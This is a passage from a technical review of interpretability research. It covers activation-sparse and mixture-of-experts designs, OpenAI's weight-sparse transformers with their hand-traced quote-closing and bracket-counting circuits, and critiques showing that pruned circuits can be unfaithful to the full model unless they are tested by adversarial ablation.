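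The interpretability test had a language model describe each of 100 neurons from its strongest activations, then use the description to predict which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. The language model's accuracy was 0.866 for the sparse model and 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss, where guessing would score 0.5. An ordinary model with equally wide layers scored 0.667, so most of the gain came from sparsity. The test included passages that did not activate the neuron, but it chose those that did in proportion to how strongly they activated it, so weak activations still counted for less.

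The ordinary model needed only an eighth as many MLP neurons to reach the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and found that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. This suggests that greater sparsity may be practical, but their models were too small to represent much abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world.

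Researchers also used the sparse model to check dictionary learning. Since they knew the vector that each neuron added to the residual stream, they could see whether a sparse autoencoder recovered it. Even when the autoencoder had the correct number of features, its closest match to each true vector had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input, reached 0.709. The result shows that a sparse description of the activations can differ considerably from the computation that produced them. Researchers can't run the same check on an ordinary model because its true components are unknown.

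Researchers can also avoid relying on the strongest activations by studying models trained on chess, where the state of the board is known. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, trained eight-layer transformers on written records of chess games. Their coverage score measures how well the best single neuron identifies each property of the board, and their reconstruction score measures how well the neurons together recover the board.

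Some of their models were mixtures of experts, which replace an MLP block with several smaller networks, called experts, and use a router to choose a few of them for each token. MoE-X, their version, uses ReLU inside the experts, and its router favors experts with fewer active neurons.

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
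| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

SoLU scored below plain GeLU on both measures of interpretability. The test covered only one kind of data and one model size, and a SoLU neuron's score may depend on whether one reads it before or after LayerNorm. Still, the original study lacked this kind of independent test, and the results show no sign of an improvement.

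The table also gives mixed evidence for sparsity. ReLU produces more zeros than GeLU but scored lower in the ordinary models. Inside a mixture of experts, switching from GeLU to ReLU raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829 but slightly lowered coverage. In other experiments, Yang and colleagues found that sparsity usually helped, though the sparsest models weren't always the most interpretable.

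The MoE-X paper also tested its models on ordinary text, with examples drawn equally from ten levels of activation, which addresses much of the later caveat about SoLU. Descriptions of the small MoE-X model's neurons were about as accurate as descriptions of sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and descriptions of the larger model's neurons were more accurate. Both MoE-X models also predicted text better than the corresponding GPT-2 models, but they used more parameters for each token. The results were mixed against an ordinary mixture of experts of the same size, which is a fairer comparison.

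### How much of the model becomes readable

Some of this readability may be a side effect of designs adopted for efficiency. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) found that neurons in ordinary mixtures of experts were less polysemantic than those in ordinary MLP blocks, especially when the router chose a smaller share of the experts.

An expert can have readable neurons and still produce unreadable output, because the chosen experts all add their results to the same coordinates of the residual stream. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, therefore gave each of 768 experts its own output coordinate. They scored how specifically a description fitted a coordinate, where a description borrowed from another coordinate would score zero. Their model scored 0.523, compared with 0.375 for an ordinary transformer and 0.268 for an ordinary mixture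 of experts. The test used only the 40 passages that activated a coordinate most strongly, so the caveat about SoLU applies here too.

Mankash and colleagues emphasise that their interpretable model had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary transformer (2.417 versus 2.452) with about the same computation. But the ordinary mixture of experts reached 2.22, so the interpretable version achieved only about 15% of its improvement over the transformer. The ordinary mixture used 3.3% more computation and about a third more parameters, which may explain some of the difference. The interpretable model also separates coordinates only within one MLP block's output, and attention and later layers can mix them again.

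A different approach is to simplify what a block computes. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) removes the activation function from the neurons and uses a separate network to select eight of them at a time from a large pool. Once they are selected, the block is just a matrix multiplication, which is much easier to analyse. At the largest compute budget, putting ReLU back made predictions worse.

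In a small model trained on children's stories, Schug compared the sets of neurons chosen for different words. The set for "dog" resembled those for other animals, but the closest matches for "wore" had no apparent connection with it. The analysis explains what the block does after choosing its neurons, but not how it chooses them. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a related limit in a design that combines its inputs by readable logical rules, where most of the inputs are still polysemantic.

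Outside language models, *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) adds SoLU to small image models to reduce interference between features.

The SoLU results fit the prediction that how much a constraint hurts performance depends on what it removes, but they don't show which abilities suffered. They more directly support the prediction that computation moves, because performance recovered once LayerNorm gave spread-out features another route to the output. They also fit the prediction about untargeted tests, since SoLU's gains appeared in the strongest activations but not in the chess scores.

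## What does training with sparse weights gain, and at what price?

The designs in the last section limited how many neurons could be active at once. Another way to make a network readable is to limit how many connections it has. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, released by Leo Gao and five colleagues at OpenAI in November 2025, describes small transformers trained with as few as one nonzero weight in a thousand. On simple tasks in Python code, their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. A few were simple enough to draw in full, and the researchers used one to predict correctly when the whole model would fail. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult.

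Gao explained the choice of weight sparsity in an undated comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Activation sparsity makes each feature active only occasionally, but it doesn't limit how many other features it can influence. Weight sparsity does limit this number, if one treats the model's own neurons and residual-stream coordinates as its features. It also rules out interference weights, the unwanted connections that arise when features share neurons. Gao saw the need to train a special model as a drawback, but the team accepted it because the circuits were so clean.

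### Training with most weights at zero

The models closely followed GPT-2's design. Most had eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 coordinates, which the researchers call channels. The full training set contained 35 billion tokens of Python code that other OpenAI models had generated, including 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive code.

In each training step, the optimiser first adjusts every weight to reduce the prediction loss, as in ordinary training. The procedure then keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if half the weights are kept, a matrix with weights 0.9, 0.05, −0.4 and 0.02 becomes 0.9, 0, −0.4 and 0. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes its absolute value large enough to be kept. The same rule applies to biases and token embeddings.

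Training starts with all weights allowed to be nonzero. The allowed fraction then falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The procedure is also meant to leave every neuron at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer neurons permanently stop activating. The researchers weren't sure they would use this minimum again, because it raised the loss.

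Activations are also limited, but less strictly than weights. Each attention or MLP block keeps only the largest quarter of the values whenever it reads from the residual stream, computes an intermediate result or writes back. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the balance between capability and interpretability.

Two further design choices affect where information could go undetected. The OpenAI team replaced LayerNorm, the step that undid part of SoLU's effect, with RMSNorm, which rescales a vector without subtracting the mean, so a zero stays zero. They also gave the model one dense part, a table that adjusts the score of every possible next token based only on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Because of it, the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow each other. The researchers thus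 deliberately moved some computation to an unconstrained part of the model, but the table is easy to read.

### Searching for the smallest circuit

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, matching the mark that opened it. In others, it has to use an earlier line to determine whether a variable holds a set or a string, or use a file's name to determine whether to open the file for reading or writing.

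The circuits are unusually fine-grained. An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key and a value at each position it can attend to. The match between query and key determines the attention weight, and the head copies the value. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* counts each coordinate of a query, key or value as a separate node. Each MLP neuron is also a node, as is each residual channel at the point where a block reads from it or writes to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another therefore forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

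Pruning looks for the fewest nodes that can still do a task. Each node i has a learned number τᵢ that decides whether its activation xᵢ stays or gives way to its average x̄ᵢ over the training data:

xᵢ → mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)x̄ᵢ, where mᵢ = 1 if τᵢ > 0, and otherwise 0

The choice is the same for every text and every position. An optimiser adjusts the numbers τᵢ to minimise:

cost = task loss + k · (number of nodes kept)

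A switch between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so the optimiser uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. When the search ends, the researchers choose the number of nodes that gives a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. Guessing between two tokens would give a loss of 0.69.

The results depend heavily on the search settings, so the team ran 256 pruning attempts for each combination of model and task. They also rescaled the pruned model's output scores to correct its confidence, but acknowledged that this step may not be justified in general.

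### How much smaller the circuits are

The team compared sparse and dense models with similar losses on the training data. At any given task loss, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. The main measure of size is the number of edges, and the average is a geometric mean across tasks, which keeps one very large circuit from dominating.

Counting edges automatically favors sparse models. In a dense model, a circuit with ten channels and ten neurons that read from them has 100 edges connecting the two groups. The same twenty nodes in a sparse model might have only fifteen. Part of the 16-fold difference could therefore appear even if both models used the same number of nodes.

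*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, by Drori, mainly argues that pruning can find circuits that the full model doesn't use, but it also includes an independent replication that measured circuit size by counting nodes. Drori trained three sparse two-layer models and a dense model on simple English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and for a similar task with two names. For choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The models had different numbers of nonzero weights, and Drori replaced pruned activations with zero instead of their average. Still, the replication suggests that the gain isn't just a result of counting edges.

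The pruned circuits are sufficient for the tasks, since they reach the target loss on their own. To test whether they are also necessary, the OpenAI researchers ablated each circuit and left the rest of the model intact. Performance fell severely, so the rest of the model could not fully replace the circuit. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing this drop with the drop from ablating random sets of components of the same size, to check that the damage is specific to the circuit.

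### How a model closes a quotation

The researchers also studied circuits for three tasks by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each. The clearest circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes strings with the matching quotation mark in two steps.

First, two neurons in the earliest MLP block read the embedding of the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.

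In the second step, an attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value. The query at the last position is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark, where the key is large. It copies that mark's type to the last position, where a positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value favours a single one.

Suppose the text has six tokens, the match between query and key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 elsewhere, and the value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one. Softmax gives the opening mark an attention weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 5), or 0.97, so the head outputs 0.97 if the mark is double and −0.97 if it is single.

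Unlike with the LSTM's heat maps, one can trace the copied value back to a single neuron and then to the quotation mark's embedding, so the attention weight has a clear meaning.

The researchers also checked some of these descriptions on ordinary training data. Average loss rose by 0.000026 when they replaced the query with a constant and by 0.000147 when they set it to zero, so describing the query as "always positive" is a good but imperfect simplification. One output of the attention head was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They picked this example because it was so clean, and other nodes were less consistent.

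This circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect its two neurons and the head's key and value channels to the rest of the network, so the same parts may do other things in other contexts. But the researchers thought 41 edges was few enough that someone might be able to find the circuit by following connections, without knowing the task in advance.

### A bracket counter that fails on long lists

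A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Its simplified version has seven nodes and four edges. The embedding of an opening bracket activates a detector. An attention head in layer 2 has a query close to zero, so it attends equally to every token and averages the detector's activation over the whole text. It writes this average to a residual channel as a measure of how deeply the list is nested. A head in layer 4 then uses this measure to determine the number of brackets, producing a strong output only when the average is high enough.

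Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the result also depends on the length of the text, and this suggests how to make the model fail. Suppose an opening bracket contributes 1 and every other token 0. In a text of ten tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the text with the nested list is 20 tokens long, its average is also 0.1, and the model would probably close the list with only one bracket. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list would probably make the model close that list with two.

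Both predictions were correct. The full, unpruned model failed to close long nested lists properly, and its mistakes varied with the strength of the nesting channel. A comment with stray brackets made it add a second closing bracket to a flat list. These results are the strongest evidence in the paper that a circuit describes the whole model, because the researchers predicted the model's behaviour on inputs unlike those used for pruning. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may count in a similar way, although other mechanisms could fail on long lists too.

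To simplify the circuit, the researchers removed parts that seemed redundant and strengthened others to compensate. For example, attention in layer 3 also writes to the nesting channel, apparently to amplify what layer 2 has written. The six channels they describe have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. They doubted that anyone could trace this circuit without starting from the task.

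They understood the third circuit less completely. It tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the position where the code creates the set or string. When the name appears again, a second head finds that position by matching the name and copies the type from it. The sparse models still had nodes that represented several concepts and concepts spread over several nodes, especially on complex tasks, though much less than dense models.

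The bracket counter also shows that knowing when a node is active may not be enough to understand it, because the nesting channel carries information in how strongly it is active. The researchers tested how common this is by restricting every node in a circuit to two values and measuring the task loss. The results were noisy, but among models of the same total size, the restriction generally did less harm to those with more nonzero weights. Greater weight sparsity made circuits smaller, but it generally made their nodes harder to treat as on-off switches. This fits the prediction that training can improve one measure of interpretability without improving others.

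### What the zeros cost

The OpenAI team estimates that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. The zeros in a sparse model usually don't save time, because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On an H100, a common AI chip, the units designed to multiply these blocks can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Nonzero weights scattered across a matrix don't form solid blocks, so multiplying by all the zeros is usually faster than skipping them.

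When fewer than about 1% of weights are nonzero, skipping the zeros on the slower units becomes worthwhile. But training also needs gradients and optimiser records for weights that are currently zero, because some may become nonzero again, and these calculations are still dense. Many neurons also stop activating during training, which wastes capacity. The researchers expect better software to help, but argue that even special hardware would need so much extra wiring that sparse models could never be as efficient as dense ones. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* presents faster software for MLP blocks with scattered zeros, but those zeros come from inactive neurons rather than zero weights, so it addresses only part of the problem.

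Because of these drawbacks, the team considers such models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". In a post accompanying *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao said the main aim was a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

### Why wider models help

For a model of a given size, fewer nonzero weights mean smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the layers while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same makes circuits smaller and predictions better. Each neuron then has fewer connections, and fewer features have to share a neuron. The wider model can also do anything the narrower one could, because it can leave the additional neurons unconnected.

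The positions of the nonzero weights also carry information. Specifying the positions of one million nonzero weights takes about 4.7 million bits if there are ten million possible positions, and about 11.4 million bits if there are a billion. So the wider network can be wired in many more ways with the same number of nonzero weights.

Although the improvement from width is real, it worsens the method's main drawback, the computation spent on zeros. Making every layer ten times wider gives each matrix 100 times as many entries, and current hardware mostly has to process the zeros too. Drori's widest sparse model had about 0.9 million nonzero weights but about 450 million places for them, while the dense model had 1.4 million weights in total.

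Training for longer doesn't bring the same benefit, since more training data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. The OpenAI team also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Barez and colleagues still list scalability and unstable training as the method's main limitations.

### Bridges to ordinary models

Because dense models need much less compute, the researchers also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with a bridge before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates them back.

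Training the sparse model and the bridges combines four terms:

loss = next-token loss + translation error + KL(dense → sparse) + KL(sparse → dense)

The translation error measures how well each bridge predicts one model's activations from the other's. For the third term, the dense model runs the first part of the computation, a bridge translates its activations, and the sparse model finishes. The last term does the same in the opposite direction. Both terms penalise any difference between the final predictions and those of the dense model alone. This encourages the two models to represent the same information at the same stage, which matching only their final outputs wouldn't do. Training covers only computations that switch models once, although a network with eight blocks allows 256 combinations of dense and sparse blocks.

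In the first experiment, the researchers gave a four-layer dense model the start of a double-quoted string. In the bridged sparse model, they found the channel that represented the type of quotation mark, changed it toward its value for a single mark, and used the bridge to translate this change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the second experiment, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to add a colon after "return True", where one doesn't belong, but the effect was weaker.

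These results show that features of the sparse model can correspond to directions in the dense model that influence its output, but not that the dense model computes those features in the same way. Training encourages the two models' activations to match between blocks, but a dense block and a sparse block could still transform them differently. The researchers present the work as preliminary, and both examples are simple choices in a small model.

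### Explaining one weight at a time

Pruning shows what a component does in one task, but the same component may do something else in other texts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether one description could cover what a single weight does across all of a model's training data.

They took nonzero weights from the MLP blocks and set one to zero at a time, recording how much the model's predictions changed at each position in a set of texts. They gave the most affected passages to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote short Python functions describing when each weight mattered. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the function only checked whether the current token was "import" or "from".

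The test of a function f is to remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only where f is true:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored where f is true − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

A second score, the inverse, measures recovery when the weight is restored only where f is false. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it at "import" and "from" leaves an increase of 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else instead leaves an increase of 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. A weight passes when recovery is at least 0.75 and the inverse is at most 0.25, so this one meets both thresholds. The function must also be false for at least half of all positions, because one that was always true would have perfect recovery without explaining anything.

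Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim generated 100 candidate functions for each weight and kept the best. With so many attempts, some will fit the original texts by luck, so they tested the chosen function on new texts. In the strictest test, the average score over ten new sets of text had to pass reliably. They applied the method to the OpenAI model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori, and Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. (In one place they describe Drori's system as a sparse core with a dense output head, but Drori's post and their own methods section describe two separate models.)

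| Model | Passed on original texts | Passed on one new set | Passed reliably on ten new sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the best guide because it removes most of the effect of luck. By that measure, the sparse models had many more interpretable weights than the dense ones, but most of their nonzero weights still failed. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract on the same work, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the weaker test on one new set. The full paper's abstract reports 12–31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any column.

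Drori's dense model is the closest control because it was trained on the same stories, but it was much narrower than the sparse models, so some of the difference could come from width. The results also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also conclude that most parameters in the sparse models are interpretable if one counts the zeros, which do nothing. About 99% of the OpenAI model's weights are zero, so that would be true even if none of the nonzero weights passed. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed the strictest test, which is more informative. In dense models, removing a single weight hardly ever had as large an effect.

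A function that passes shows when a weight matters but not what it contributes. The functions can also use only nearby tokens, so a weight can seem uninterpretable because the description is too limited. One weight in the quote-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token, but 0.83 when it could also use up to eight tokens before it. A richer kind of description might therefore explain some of the weights counted as failures.

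A neuron's weights can also reveal detail that its activations don't show. A neuron in the OpenAI model that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, some of which separately handle numbers with one, two or three digits. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron that seems to detect verbs of speech gets positive input from words such as "whispered" and "shouted" and negative input from "thought" and "believed". Training didn't directly reward either model for having weights that a short function could describe, so the higher pass rates are some evidence that weight sparsity has benefits beyond small circuits.

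Extra sparsity raises the loss, but this only partly supports the first prediction, because the loss is an average over all tokens. The OpenAI team found that sparse and dense models did badly on largely the same tokens. The correlation was about as strong as between dense models trained from different random seeds, so there is no sign that sparsity did unusual harm to particular abilities. But their data was generated Python, much of it deliberately simple, so the prediction still needs a test on text that requires rare knowledge.

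## Do the small circuits found in sparse models show what the models compute?

The OpenAI team's pruning method looks for a small set of parts that can do a task by themselves, but the full model may do the task differently. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, which Jacob Drori posted in February 2026 as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes circuits that look readable but work differently from the models they came from. The pruning seems to cause this more than the sparse training does. Stricter ablation exposes missing parts, but the circuits that pass it are much larger. In a test on an ordinary model, the circuit grew from 6 parts to 150. Nobody seems to have tried stricter ablation on weight-sparse circuits yet.

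### Circuits that work differently from the full model

Pruning can create something new even though it only decides which nodes stay. A model with 10,000 nodes has about 10⁸⁷ possible sets of 30 nodes, and an optimiser searches among these for one that does the task well. Drori cites earlier research in which similar searches of models with random weights found networks that performed well on vision tasks.

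Drori therefore pruned a sparse model for a nonsense task it could not have learned. The ordinary task was to continue a phrase such as "when mia was at the park" with "he" or "she", depending on the name. In the nonsense version, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the correct word. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

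The model already distinguished male from female names, so the search only had to connect that information to different words. Drori found it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more nodes. But a small circuit with low loss doesn't prove that the full model performs the task.

Circuits for real tasks had problems too. In one pronoun circuit, all the attention nodes belonged to a single head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. But pruning removed all of the head's query and key nodes, so in the circuit every token received equal attention. The circuit still worked because its remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and barely to other words. If the name has a value of 1 and six other tokens have values near 0, equal attention passes on about a seventh of the signal, but the sign still indicates the gender. The circuit shows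 how a model could choose a pronoun without locating the name, although the full model does locate it.

Another task used sentences with two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun has to match the first name. In a circuit for this task, one node had a positive activation at the last token only if the first name was female, and the circuit used it to make "him" less likely. In the full model, the node's activation at that position didn't depend on the first name. In a circuit for choosing between a question mark and a full stop, another node separated questions from other sentences, but only after pruning.

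Drori's remaining example is less convincing. A node that was negative for female names in the pruned model was positive for male names in the full one. Male names apparently gave the higher value in both models, so pruning may just have shifted the activations by a constant. Drori doesn't measure how many nodes change roles.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

The strongest test was whether circuits behave like the full model on new prompts. For the task with two names, Drori pruned only on sentences with one male and one female name. Two rules give the right answer on all of these sentences but give different answers when both names have the same gender.

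| Prompt | Match the first name | Use the opposite gender to the second name |
|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him | him |
| "when leo went to the shop, alex urged" (both male) | him | her |

The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.89 when the genders differed and 0.81 when they were the same, counting only "him" and "her" as possible answers. It must therefore rely mainly on the first name, though the small drop means it may also use the other rule to a minor extent.

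Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points and orders of examples, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which means they followed the wrong rule. The post shows these failures as a large spike in a histogram but doesn't give their number. Other runs with the same settings produced circuits that behaved quite differently on these prompts.

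Better-chosen examples would have ruled out the wrong rule here. But researchers often prune because they don't yet know which rules the model might be using, so they can't always tell which examples they need.

The OpenAI team's bracket counter had passed a comparable test, since it correctly predicted how the full model would fail on long lists. So pruning can find circuits that describe the model well, but researchers can't tell whether it has from the loss on the pruning examples. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) studies this problem in dense and weight-sparse models, trained with three random seeds at each level of sparsity.

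### How a circuit can pass with important parts missing

A commenter on Drori's post described similar failures in other work and suggested an explanation. A search that can ablate many nodes at once can remove important nodes whose effects cancel out. The remaining nodes then give the right answer even though the model depends on the ablated ones.

A circuit can pass tests of both sufficiency and necessity while leaving out the node with the largest effect. Suppose four nodes contribute +2, +5, −4 and −1 to a model's score for "she" minus its score for "he". The total is +2, so the model predicts "she". Keeping only the first node also gives +2, because the other three add up to zero, so this one-node circuit is sufficient. It also seems necessary, because removing it from the full model leaves a total of 0, and the two words score equally. But removing only the second node changes the total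 to −3, and the model predicts "he".

The OpenAI team checked that ablating a circuit severely damages performance. This shows that the nodes in the circuit matter, but it doesn't show that the other nodes don't, so it can't rule out this problem.

Normalisation can also help an incomplete circuit. Removing nodes makes the residual stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides it by a smaller number and enlarges what remains.

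Suppose 20 nodes each write 0.5 in the direction of "she", for a total of 10, and the whole stream also has size 10. Dividing the total by the stream's size gives a signal of 1. If pruning keeps only two of these nodes, they write a total of 1. If the stream has also shrunk to size 1, the signal after division is still 1, whereas dividing by the full model's stream size of 10 would give 0.1.

Drori confirmed that the stream was smaller after pruning, then repeated the pruning with the divisors fixed at the full model's values. The circuits needed for a given loss became much larger. Fixing the divisors also improved performance on same-gender prompts in the widest model tested for this, with 3,072 channels, but worsened it in the model with 1,024 channels. Drori was surprised and suggested that the search settings might be the cause, because all 100 runs for each model and task shared one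 set of tuned settings. Fixing the divisors removes one way for a circuit to pass unfairly, but cancellation remains possible.

A circuit that is sufficient to produce an answer can also leave out a second route to it. Korznikov and colleagues looked for such routes in their model with sparse activations, using 16 prompts in the style of children's stories. Circuits of 20 neurons gave the correct word, on average, 1.01 times the probability that the full model gave it. Removing a circuit left a median of 12% of the original probability, whereas in one example, removing 11 random neurons left 99.8%. But for 5 of the 16 prompts, more than 20% remained, and for some of these much of the prediction survived, so other parts of the model could also produce the answer.

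### How far Drori's results reach

The results apply most directly to Drori's version of the pruning method. The OpenAI team replaced removed activations with their averages, but Drori replaced them with zero after finding that this usually gave smaller circuits. A commenter reported that averages generally gave smaller ones. Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed about 100 nodes.

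*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* argues that the type of ablation determines what the circuit has to do. If removed nodes keep their average values, the circuit only has to supply what differs from the average, but if they are set to zero, it also has to make up for the missing averages. Using a more precise method, the same paper found that two well-known circuits were much less faithful than earlier researchers had reported.

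Replacing pruned nodes with their averages wouldn't solve every problem. The cancelling nodes in the example could cancel just as well around their averages. If pruning removes all of a head's keys, using averages gives every token the same key, which would normally still make attention uniform. But the search might keep different nodes when it uses averages, so we can't assume that the OpenAI circuits fail as often as Drori's.

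Drori's models were also small, with two layers and at most 1.3 million nonzero weights, and the post covers only three simple language tasks. Drori says the results reveal a flaw in the pruning algorithm and have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. The last section's evidence from single weights, for example, doesn't depend on this type of pruning, because the rest of the model stayed in place.

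However, the 16-fold difference in circuit size depends on the pruning. If pruning omits more of what matters in sparse models than in dense ones, it exaggerates the benefit of sparsity, and the reverse understates it. Drori proposes choosing a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. The OpenAI team doesn't seem to have published a reply.

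That better measure is hard to find. Drori ablated each node separately and ranked the nodes by how much the task loss rose. All the circuits examined lacked many of the 20 top-ranked nodes. But the missing nodes were often active on almost every token, and Drori suspected that they mainly kept activations in their usual range. If so, a circuit could omit them and still describe the part of the computation that distinguishes one answer from another.

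### Ablating the worst possible combination

As a remedy, the commenter who described cancellation proposed testing a circuit by removing different subsets of the nodes outside it. If the model doesn't need those nodes, it should still give the right answer whichever ones researchers remove. In the example with four nodes, the circuit containing only the first would fail if researchers removed the second node and kept the other two.

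Testing every combination is impossible, because 1,000 nodes have about 10³⁰¹ subsets. Researchers can instead remove nodes at random, or run an adversarial search, in which an optimiser looks for the combination that does the most damage. The search needs limits, because it might otherwise break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. The commenter's group makes the optimiser choose one combination for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't tailor the damage to each text.

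*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) compared this approach with ordinary pruning. It divided the weight matrices of an ordinary four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the full model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the probability that the circuits from each pruning method gave the same word. Random and adversarial ablation could partly or completely remove the pieces outside the circuit.

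| Pruning method | Pieces kept | All others removed | Others ablated at random | Others ablated by an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Only testing with the adversary showed that the six-piece circuit was incomplete. Random ablation didn't, perhaps because many random changes tend to average out. Both circuits also gave "her" a higher probability than the full model did, because the search rewarded them for predicting the correct word rather than for matching the model. A circuit that outperforms its model in this way has probably lost something that normally lowers the correct word's probability.

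The small circuit that ordinary pruning found is a real part of the mechanism, but not the whole. Its six pieces correspond almost exactly to the two strongest pathways in the larger circuit. One pathway carries information about gender from "princess", and the other detects the verb "lost". The six pieces also predicted "her" in "The lady lost her crown". Braun and colleagues conclude that these pieces can produce the word but can't suppress the alternatives.

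In another example, the model had to close an angle bracket after "< u , v". Removing certain pieces of attention in layer 1 from the full model reduced the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model depended heavily on them. Ordinary ablation hid this dependence, because removing them from the circuit had no visible effect when all the pieces outside the circuit were missing too. With the adversary active, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015.

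Braun and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers find circuits by ablation without an adversary, which includes much of the field. But their stricter test has no natural stopping point. For their decomposition of the whole model, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83 after the adversary had taken 20 optimisation steps and 25.3 after 160. They don't consider complete resistance to the adversary desirable, so they have to decide how strong the adversary should be. The larger circuits are incomplete, since the adversary reduced the probability of "her" below the full model's. They are also harder to understand, and the researchers traced the main pathways through the 150 pieces but didn't attempt to explain all of them.

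The test used an ordinary model, so it doesn't show how well circuits in weight-sparse models would survive. An adversary might have less to exploit in a sparse model, because each node has fewer connections through which effects could cancel.

### Sparse weights without simpler decisions

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether sparse image models also have simpler circuits. The OpenAI models were sparse through much of their training, but Zhang started with a vision transformer that had already learned to classify photographs, removed 70% or 90% of its weights, and then trained it further to recover accuracy. Zhang also gave an unpruned copy the same further training, to separate the effects of removing weights from those of the extra training.

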